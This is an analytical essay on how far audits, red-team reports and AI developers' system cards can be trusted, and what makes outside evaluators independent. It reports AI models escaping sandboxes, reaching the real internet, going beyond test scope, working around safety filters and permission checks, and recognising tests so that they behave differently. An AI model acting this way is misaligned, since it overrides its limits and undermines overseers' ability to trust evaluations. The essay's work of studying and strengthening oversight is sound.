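| Nine serious findings, all repaired | Strong support | Depends on the repairs and on what else the testers tried |
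| Clean report after a two-hour test | Some support, if the control sets no minimum effort | Almost none |
| Clean report that omits a serious finding | Looks like support unless the accountant checks the logs | Misleading |
| Need for an independent tester | Moderate, since records show much of what happened | High, unless someone else checks the tester's work |

The tester's independence matters less for the first claim because the accountant can check most of the facts without trusting the tester. An independent accountant can compare test dates, repair records and approvals, which exist outside the report. For the second claim, the accountant needs to know what the testers tried, what they saw and how they judged it, much of which only the testers know. A SOC 2 opinion therefore normally supports the first claim, because it is a conclusion about controls and the test is one of those controls.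 The accountant would need a different requirement and much more work to support the second.

A bank's purchasing department can easily see "no exceptions noted" beside "penetration testing" in a table and take this for a clean test result. It may never see the penetration test itself. On its website, the vendor reduces the whole report to a badge that says "SOC 2 compliant", although the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that accountants never use the term compliance in these examinations. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how buyers demand a SOC 2 report, then relax and move on when they get one, because the auditor's signature seems to make further checks unnecessary.

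The report usually contains enough detail to correct the mistake. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises readers to evaluate the scope, the rigour of the testing and the findings before they rely on the conclusion. In the bank's case, this would mean checking whether the accountant tested the penetration-testing control by repeating the attacks or only by inspecting the penetration-test report.

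### How to check an in-house test

An auditor who wants to rely more heavily on a company's own test can take several steps, which follow from the general rules on evidence and don't require the company to replace its testers.

- Inspect the scope. The auditor compares the test plan with the live system and asks who removed anything from it. This can show that the testers never attacked the payment connection, or that they tested an older version.
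- Inspect the raw logs. These should come from the system that recorded them, preferably through the auditor's own access, because a folder of logs that the testers have selected is only another kind of report.
- Watch the test run. The auditor sees directly what the testers do and how they record it. But observation covers only the moments when the auditor is there, and AS 1105 warns that people may work differently when someone is watching.
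- Repeat a sample. Auditors call this reperformance. If possible, the auditor should choose which attacks to repeat and bring in a specialist to run them.
- Trace findings to the report. The auditor starts from the team's issue tracker, messages and first draft, and checks that each serious finding appears in the final version or that someone recorded a good reason for leaving it out.

Interviews with the company's staff help an auditor decide where to look, but under AS 1105 they aren't enough by themselves to support a conclusion about a control.

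### The refund agent's red-team report

To see how these checks might apply, suppose the vendor's red team sent the refund agent 2,000 hostile conversations before a major release and reported no serious weakness. The team reports to the head of security, who doesn't manage the agent's engineers. The bank asks its auditor how much to rely on the report.

The auditor first reads the test plan, which covers the chat window and the refund function. The team tested version 4.0, but the bank is about to install 4.1, which has new instructions for handling complaints. Even if the report is accurate about 4.0, the auditor asks the vendor to list the changes and marks complaints as needing fresh tests.

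Next, the auditor draws 60 of the 2,000 conversations at random and reads them in full. If the team had wrongly marked 100 successful attacks as failures, the sample would have less than a 5% chance of missing them all. If the team had mislabelled only 10, that chance would be about 74%. Random sampling is therefore likely to catch a team that is careless or dishonest throughout, but it will probably miss one that has hidden only its worst result.

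The auditor compares the report with other records to look for hidden results. The agent's server recorded 2,140 test conversations in those weeks, 140 more than the report covers. The red team says these were trial runs during setup. The auditor reads all 140 and finds two in which the agent sent a refund to the wrong account. The testers had attributed this to a fault in their test environment. They may be right or honestly mistaken, but they decided a doubtful case in their employer's favour and didn't mention it. AS 1105 would require an auditor to resolve such an inconsistency, so the auditor asks an engineer from outside the vendor to try to reproduce the fault.

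The auditor also has a specialist repeat some of the attacks. According to the report, one message failed all 50 times that the red team tried it. The specialist tries it 50 times and succeeds three times. The team's figures could still be accurate, because an attack with a true success rate of 3% would fail 50 times in a row about 22% of the time. But its conclusion that the message doesn't work is wrong, and 50 attempts were too few to support it.

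The auditor now knows three things that were not in the clean report: the vendor's records of the 2,000 conversations seem accurate, two doubtful refunds need an explanation, and at least one attack sometimes works. Once the vendor has explained the refunds and dealt with the attack, the bank can use the in-house test as evidence, even though the testers are the vendor's employees.

The checks are less useful for attacks that the team never thought of. Under AS 1105, auditors who select specific items to examine can't project the results to the items they didn't select, and a red team's results likewise can't be projected to attacks it didn't try. The auditor could report that the vendor described its tests accurately. To conclude that the agent resists attack, the auditor would need a stated requirement, such as a maximum success rate for named types of attack, and enough attempts of each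 type to measure that rate.

### The dispute over fast SOC 2 reports

So far the accountant has been the dependable party. In 2026 the AICPA spent much of the year warning that this wasn't always so.

The trouble began with software that collects evidence for SOC 2 reports. Dozens of companies now sell it, and it can improve the evidence by letting accountants get records directly from a client's systems instead of asking for screenshots. But most of these companies aren't accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so some refer their customers to firms that can. Some advertise a finished report within weeks or even hours. In February, the Journal of Accountancy quoted Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, as seeing signs that the push for "fast and easy" was reducing quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, which performs these examinations, described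 reports from one firm that differed only in the client's logo. The article also warned that rushed examiners may rely too much on what the client tells them.

Most of the critics it quotes work for competitors of the fast firms, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The software companies reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Speed alone doesn't prove that an examination was bad, but a very short one leaves little time for the sort of checks the refund agent's report needed.

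In March an anonymous group made much more serious allegations against Delve, one of the software companies. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of faking evidence and of writing auditors' conclusions for firms that then rubber-stamped them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group were former customers working from a leaked spreadsheet, and they alleged that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve denied the accusations, saying that independent auditors were responsible for the final opinions and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

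This is the most detailed public account of how SOC 2 assurance might fail on a large scale, but it is an accusation, not an established case. Some similarity is innocent, because small software companies that use the same tool may well have the same controls. Identical test results, or conclusions written before the accountant had seen any evidence, would be much harder to explain. On its *System and Organization Controls* page, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it doesn't name. It promises action against members who failed to follow professional standards, were not enrolled in peer review or had no licence, and says it helps state regulators deal with unlicensed firms.

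The AICPA's ethics guidance from April shows how a software company can weaken an accountant's independence without owning any part of the firm. The software company may supply most of the firm's clients, set the examination fee, impose a deadline or charge the accountant for access to the evidence. The Journal of Accountancy treats these arrangements as possible threats of self-interest and undue influence. They resemble arrangements in which the auditee pays the auditor, except that an accountant who depends on referrals has to please the software company as well as the client.

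In May the AICPA issued guidance on SOC 2 risks to its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that one file often isn't enough to reveal the problem, because a template looks reasonable until a reviewer sees it again in another file. If deadlines look unrealistic or there are other warning signs, reviewers may compare several examinations, often about five, from different partners. If risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the firm didn't respond to each client's risks, the work fails to meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished work. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the people leading reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work.

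A large customer can also use this method. A bank with forty software suppliers probably holds several SOC 2 reports from the same accounting firm, and it can compare them to see whether the firm tested a payroll service and a refund agent in exactly the same way.

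## Can an AI developer's own adversarial tests count as evidence?

The vendor of the refund agent probably didn't train its own AI model but pays to use a frontier model, whose developer has published a system card with its own test results. The bank then has two first-party reports to judge, and it can inspect much less of the developer's report. A vendor that wants the bank's business may open its logs to the bank's auditor, but a developer with a huge number of customers is unlikely to do that for one of them.

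A sceptic could reject the developer's results with a short argument:

1. The developer gains from a clean report.
2. The developer controls the scope of its tests, the effort behind them and the publication of the results.
3. Outsiders can't check the results.
4. Therefore the tests are no basis for assurance.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a milder case in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how this has gone in other industries, but they want auditors to verify developers' safety claims rather than ignore them. Some of the group work for organisations that test AI models and might gain from more outside auditing.

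The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that outsiders can't check the developer's results. The auditor of the refund agent also faced testers who had a stake in the results and controlled their own work, and addressed this by reading logs and repeating attacks. If outsiders can check a developer's results, the first two premises only affect how much checking is needed. If they can't, those two premises are enough reason to discount any result that favours the developer.

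### What a developer stands to gain

The first premise is largely true. A bad result can delay a release or force the developer to sell a less convenient product. Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5.1 was among its strongest yet at hacking, so it gave the filters that block dangerous requests a wide safety margin. Anthropic acknowledges in the model's *System Card* (2026) that these filters also block some harmless requests.

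A developer also has a real incentive to avoid failures, because an unsafe model may drive away customers and bring lawsuits, but it bears only part of the harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of the models' hacking skills. Such incidents harm the owners of those systems first.

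The premise also relies on clean reports always being more profitable than alarming ones. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that this figure rested on just 198 manual reviews. Epoch AI, a research organisation, later examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The announcement was therefore at least partly justified, but it was also good advertising, so an alarming result doesn't always go against the developer's interest.

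Other admissions have no obvious commercial use. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models and was also less honest under pressure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison when tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards.

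OpenAI had also disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). LobsterBlog describes a July disclosure that OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

These admissions are easier to believe than praise because they go against the companies' own interests, but they don't show that the companies disclosed everything. A developer may publish moderate failures partly to look candid, and only someone with access to its records could tell whether it held back worse ones.

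### Control over scope, effort and publication

The second premise is also mostly true. Anthropic ran most of the Mythos 5.1 tests itself, and it both sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for two dangers: AI that automates AI research, and AI that helps people develop new biological or chemical weapons.

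Developers' control over effort does benefit the reader, though, because they can put in more effort than outsiders can. They can start while they are still training a model, study its internal workings and watch how it behaves in ordinary use. For example, Anthropic monitors the use of its models inside the company, and caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. An outsider who read 1,000 of those responses would have had at least a 90% chance of seeing none of this. In the earlier model of a clean report, the developer has a high chance of finding a flaw and an unknown chance of reporting it.

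Control over publication has no such advantage. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld bad results. Even outsiders' findings may reach the public in the developer's words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists a correction, made a day after publication, to its account of findings by an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research. The account hadn't matched the latest version of Eleos's report. This looks like an honest mistake, but people who read only the card couldn't have noticed it.

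### Three system cards

Anthropic published system cards for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its tests of each model included hacking skill, knowledge of dangerous biology, responses to harmful requests and alignment, which roughly means whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

One of the Mythos 5.1 tests simulated a campaign to manipulate public opinion. A version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for the model and used simulated people as targets. Those objections are reasonable, but Anthropic also decided a doubtful case in its own favour, much as the vendor's red team did with the two strange refunds. Unlike the red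 team, Anthropic published the score and its reasons, so readers can dispute the decision.

The Opus 5.5 card contains a similar judgement about AI research. Anthropic reports that its internal measures don't show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI.

Anthropic had teams use Mythos 5.2 on two scientific scenarios, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. In each scenario, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model was still below its higher threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what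 score would have crossed the threshold. This is a serious gap, because an auditor needs a stated requirement.

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox (a closed computing environment) and placed Mythos 5.2 in it. The model used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

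It is hard to know how far to trust the improvement. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how treating situations as tests changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, the bank can't tell whether the 3.1% figure is accurate or makes the model look better than it is.

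### What the outside testers did

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested all three of these models before their release, as well as the earlier Mythos 5. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

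The later tests relied heavily on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran a few tests of its own, but Anthropic supplied its main evidence, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) ran five tasks, also over ten business days. In its summary on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

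Anthropic describes METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own assessment, and it uses similar words about outside testing in the Opus 5.5 card. This agreement supports Anthropic's assessments less than it seems to. METR did not intend its work on Opus 5.5 to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and it did not try to assess the model's alignment. The agreement on Mythos 5.1 is also weaker support because much of METR's evidence came from Anthropic.

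In November METR published a fuller assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a speedup factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. The central estimate fits Anthropic's report that it saw no sustained doubling, but the top of the range doesn't. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. METR's estimate doesn't prove the decision wrong, but it makes the decision look much closer than "consistent" would suggest.

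### When outsiders found something new

The clearest challenge to a developer's conclusion came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the model with internet access, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). LobsterBlog reports that AISI noticed the incident on 28 July, contained it within an hour and found no resulting harm.

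Four days earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as very low. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from its models from very low to low, citing incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic discovered some of those incidents itself, so the change can't be credited entirely to AISI. The 39% in Anthropic's later sandbox test suggests that AISI's result was not a fluke, although the two set-ups were very different.

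In another case, preparing for outside scrutiny exposed a gap in the developer's own search. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where Claude had reached the real internet, and reported three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it discovered a set that its search had missed and found a fourth incident there. It then screened roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

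The second search is much better evidence than the first, but it used a Claude model to review the conduct of Claude models, which is a new kind of self-review threat. It found all four known incidents, which is some reassurance, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. However, the people who designed the search already knew what those four incidents looked like.

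Outsiders have also added smaller findings. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic published the incident and rated it low severity. AISI tested Opus 5's ability to attack a simulated company network. The model completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, according to Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card*, an anonymous blogger's account of findings that Anthropic reproduced word for word. AISI also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment test. This is consistent with Anthropic's 43%, which counts only cases where the suspicion affected a choice. The AISI result still gives the bank another reason to be cautious about good results.

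### Checking the method and the reasoning

Some tests are too demanding for outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and expertise for this work. It therefore asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final process in response, and published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The reviewers still had to rely on OpenAI's records, but they could object to a badly designed experiment.

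Outsiders can review a developer's argument in the same way. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed very low sabotage risk. They published the report alongside an internal review and one by METR. METR later read an unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though further analysis would have improved some parts.

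METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* sets out three useful questions for such a review: whether the developer explains its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether the reviewer agrees with the claim overall. A developer can explain its evidence clearly even when the reasoning doesn't support the claim and the reviewer disagrees with it.

The value of these reviews depends on what the reviewers can see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when writing *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. They could tell whether the argument was coherent, but not whether the report left out a transcript that would have undermined it.

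The third premise is therefore not true in general, because outsiders have checked some results, methods and arguments. It is still true of most numbers in a system card, at least for a customer such as the bank.

### Why a model is harder to test than a network

AI models have no agreed list of known flaws like the ones vulnerability scanners use, partly because people use the same model for so many purposes. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025, notes that this makes it hard to anticipate every risk. Two teams can both report that they "tested for misuse" and have hardly any tests in common.

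Results also depend on the testers' effort and how they phrase their requests. A model may fail at a task until someone gives it better instructions or tools, so a report that a model "could not" do something partly reflects how it was tested. AISI thought it was far from being able to claim that its tests drew out the most a determined user might achieve. Its quick automated tests took a few days, its most thorough ones took several weeks, and its expert red-teamers usually tried each scenario only once. METR's failure to find an upper limit for Mythos 5 in June 2026 suggests that this is still a problem.

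Models also change quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within five months. METR recorded its observations of an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the model's release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that audit findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold.

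Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently from how it would in real use, which makes a good result weaker evidence.

Hiring an outside tester doesn't remove any of these difficulties, and outside testers make their own mistakes. The same evaluation partner built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents, and a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its own incident. It resumed most of its testing only after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

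### Which claims a developer's tests can support

A reader can accept some claims in a system card from the developer alone and others only after checking them, but cannot accept one of the claims at all. The sceptic's conclusion is too strong because it treats all these claims alike.

| Claim | Example | Are the developer's own tests enough? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw exists | Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters | Yes, unless the flaw is also good advertising |
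| The developer tried a fix | Anthropic adjusted Fable 5.1's filters to block fewer harmless requests | Yes, if it describes what it changed |
| The fix works | The adjusted filters still stop dangerous requests | Only with checking, including attacks that the fix wasn't designed for |
| The model misbehaves at a certain rate in a named test | 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandbox | Only with checking of the set-up and the records |
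| The model is below a threshold | Mythos 5.2 and biological weapons | Only with checking, and only if the threshold is clear |
| The testers found no critical way round the safeguards | Fable 5.1 | Only with checking of who searched, how and for how long |
| The model is safe | Any model | No |

An outside evaluator's clean report couldn't support the last claim either, since it would cover only a sample of the possible attacks. In its August risk report, Anthropic combines tests with arguments about how it trained its models, what they could do undetected and whether its monitoring would limit the damage. It lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This combination is a more plausible basis for a claim about risk than a clean result, but an auditor would have to examine each part of the argument.

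Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such examinations. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible, and they describe the lowest as the best of current practice. A bank that relies on a system card today therefore usually has to trust the developer to some extent.

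The card can still be useful to a bank that doesn't trust it much. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify. If the refund agent runs on Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1, the bank should find out what happens when a customer says that a manager has already approved the refund.

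## What makes an outside evaluator of an AI system independent

The bank could trust a developer's system card more if an outside evaluator had checked the results. But an evaluator can be a separate organisation and still rely on the developer for money, access to unreleased models and permission to publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessment at the end of 2025 was voluntary and mostly involved a few developers. Evaluators depended on those companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and most could use a model only as an ordinary customer does.

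The bank therefore needs to know the terms the evaluator worked under. Developers rarely publish these contracts, but in November 2025 OpenAI publicly described its terms for outside testers and included excerpts from the agreements.

### Who chooses the evaluator

A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pick a lenient one, or hire several and publicise the most favourable report. Before a model is released, the developer nearly always chooses the evaluator, because nobody else can grant access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with developers on 12 of them and alone on the other three, which cover the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download. An evaluator can therefore choose which model to test, but normally only once the model is public.

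Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable evaluator. They note that some system cards don't name the evaluators, so nobody can follow up with them. They also propose that evaluators register their questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. If a public register also named the evaluator, customers would notice when a report failed to appear.

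### Who pays

An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either direct payment or free use of its models, though some decline it. The payment never depends on the results, so it can't buy a favourable report, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an evaluator may still believe that future work or access depends on one. Many assessors are also small organisations, which makes them more vulnerable to financial dependence, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*.

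In other fields, auditors may treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their yearly fees. That limit would be hard to meet for evaluators of frontier AI because there are few frontier developers. An evaluator with four equally large clients would get 25% of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher, or that evaluators could also work for other kinds of companies.

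METR has taken no money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations and refuses any from employees of frontier developers. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. However, developers give it a significant amount of free model access, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer in a dispute with METR probably couldn't bankrupt it, but could make its work more expensive by withdrawing that access.

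Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having developers pay their own auditors. Donations and public money are already in use, and a common fund like the one that paid Gujarat's pollution auditors would be another option. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. At $1 million each, auditing six developers twice a year would cost $12 million annually, which the industry could easily afford. It would be harder to agree on who should run the fund and choose the auditors.

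### Who sets the scope

An honest evaluator may miss a flaw because it lies outside what they were allowed to examine. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat such a partial result as if it covered the whole company. For example, an evaluator may test the best-known product while the company's staff use a riskier internal model with wider permissions. The developer may loosen a filter after the test. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model refuses a harmful request in a chat window but carries it out once a vendor connects it to a payment system. The public product may be secure while thieves can copy the model from a poorly protected server.

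OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. For GPT-5, it coordinated tests of hacking, deception, long autonomous tasks and the planning of laboratory work. The evaluators therefore had some freedom over how they tested, but OpenAI had considerable influence over what they tested. AISI considers the freedom to choose which risks to examine part of an evaluator's independence.

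Some evaluators have tested systems that customers never see. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems that Anthropic uses to catch misbehaving AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. These exercises had a much wider scope than a test of the finished model, but the one at Anthropic covered only some of its monitoring systems.

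### What access the evaluator gets

An evaluator with too little access will miss flaws. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and some of the company's own test results. Several organisations could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. Reading it can show that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test when its answers alone might not.

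It also matters which version of the model an evaluator tests. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that it had given outside assessors both early versions of its model o3 and the final launch candidates. The assessors included METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. An evaluator with access to both versions can check whether an early result still holds at launch.

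Evaluators also need to keep their test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model to pass. OpenAI has agreed not to retain data from some of the evaluators who use its models. Brundage and colleagues want every developer to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's tests without consent.

### Who may edit or delay the report

Evaluators who find a serious flaw may be unable to report it. METR did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR therefore asks readers not to regard that work as an audit.

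Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, assessors must submit their publications for its written approval. OpenAI says it checks them for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on o1 among those published after its review. But the excerpts don't limit its grounds for refusing or set a deadline for its reply. Anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased version of a model also counts as confidential. A version without safeguards may never be released, so a flaw found in it could stay secret for a long time. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably be out of date.

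A developer has good reasons to check a draft report, which could contain factual errors or instructions for an attack. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies be allowed to correct mistakes and respond to findings at fixed points, with their objections recorded, and that disputes over redactions go to arbitration. The developer could then protect its secrets without being able to veto the conclusion.

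A published disagreement is better evidence of an evaluator's freedom than a contract clause. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion, but because of later evidence, including its own tests.

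METR published this review with a second version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends that readers use the original. Readers can therefore see the faults as METR first found them. This one public disagreement shows that METR could publicly tell a developer that its evidence was inadequate, but it doesn't prove that no other criticism was held back.

### Whether staff hold shares or change sides

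Evaluators who own shares in a developer lose money if a bad report lowers the share price. Those who hope to work there may not want to embarrass a future employer, and those who have just left may be judging their own work or their friends' work. Accountants call these threats self-interest, self-review and familiarity, and they can arise even if a foundation pays the evaluator's salary.

Financial ties to AI developers are hard to avoid because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar the lead auditor from directly holding shares in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They leave open what to do about indirect holdings, such as an index fund that includes the company. Former employees of a private company may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

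They also want cooling-off periods, during which a person may not move between an auditor and a company it audits, in either direction. If a long period would exclude too many experts, someone who recently left the company could do a narrow technical job for the audit but not lead it. That expert might still end up doing most of the work while someone else leads the audit in name only. Having the lead auditor sign the findings would at least make somebody answerable for them, and the same practice has improved company audits.

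METR's published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report. Such disclosure is much more useful to a reader such as the bank than a general promise, because it shows which people had ties to which developer.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. It covers evaluators' independence, their access and the transparency of their work. Brundage and colleagues describe it as part of the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI. Under AEF-1, evaluators should choose their own methods, and their payment should not depend on the results. They must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Readers should also be able to learn who the evaluators were, what they examined, how the developer limited their access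 and what restrictions applied to publication.

AEF-1 relies heavily on disclosure to deal with conflicts of interest. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer would have to reveal this, and the reader would have to decide how far to discount the report. That seems a sensible starting point for a field with few experts, but disclosure doesn't remove the financial pressure on the evaluator. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to the standard, so evaluators have partly written their own rules.

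Others have proposed similar lists. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* calls for assessments to disclose technical matters such as the system tested, the tools it could use, the resources available and the checks on the results. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also calls for disclosure of the method and its limitations, as well as potential conflicts of interest.

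### What developers use outside assessments for

In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes what its members want from outsiders and divides that work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's work. They may repeat its tests, which can reveal mistakes in the set-up or show that a small change in wording alters the result. More often they repeat only the most important tests, such as one in which the model scored just below a danger threshold. They may instead review the method, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to carry out real attacks or just skill at puzzles. This can expose a badly designed test but not a mistake in running it. Or they may review the whole argument from evidence to conclusion, looking for unstated assumptions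 or unfavourable results that the developer dismissed. This relies on the developer's documents, which may describe how a safeguard should work rather than how it actually works.

In robustness work, outsiders test the same claim with their own methods. They may measure the model's abilities differently or attack its safeguards as a criminal would. The Frontier Model Forum expects this to reveal failures that the developer's methods would miss. Robustness work is also much closer to what the bank wants, because a second method is less likely to miss the same failures as the first.

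Supplementation means lending the developer extra people or expertise, such as biologists who help design a test. This can raise the chance of finding a flaw, but the Forum describes it as less about evaluating safety claims. If the developer directs the work, it is still first-party testing. The term "external experts" in a system card may refer to any of the three, so the bank should ask which.

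### Producing evidence and reviewing it

The Forum's categories mix two jobs. Some evaluators run tests and produce new facts about a model, while others read the developer's evidence and judge whether it supports a claim. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research writing on LessWrong, argues that these jobs need different skills and that one organisation needn't do both. He counts METR's and AISI's tests of dangerous abilities as the first job and METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report as the second.

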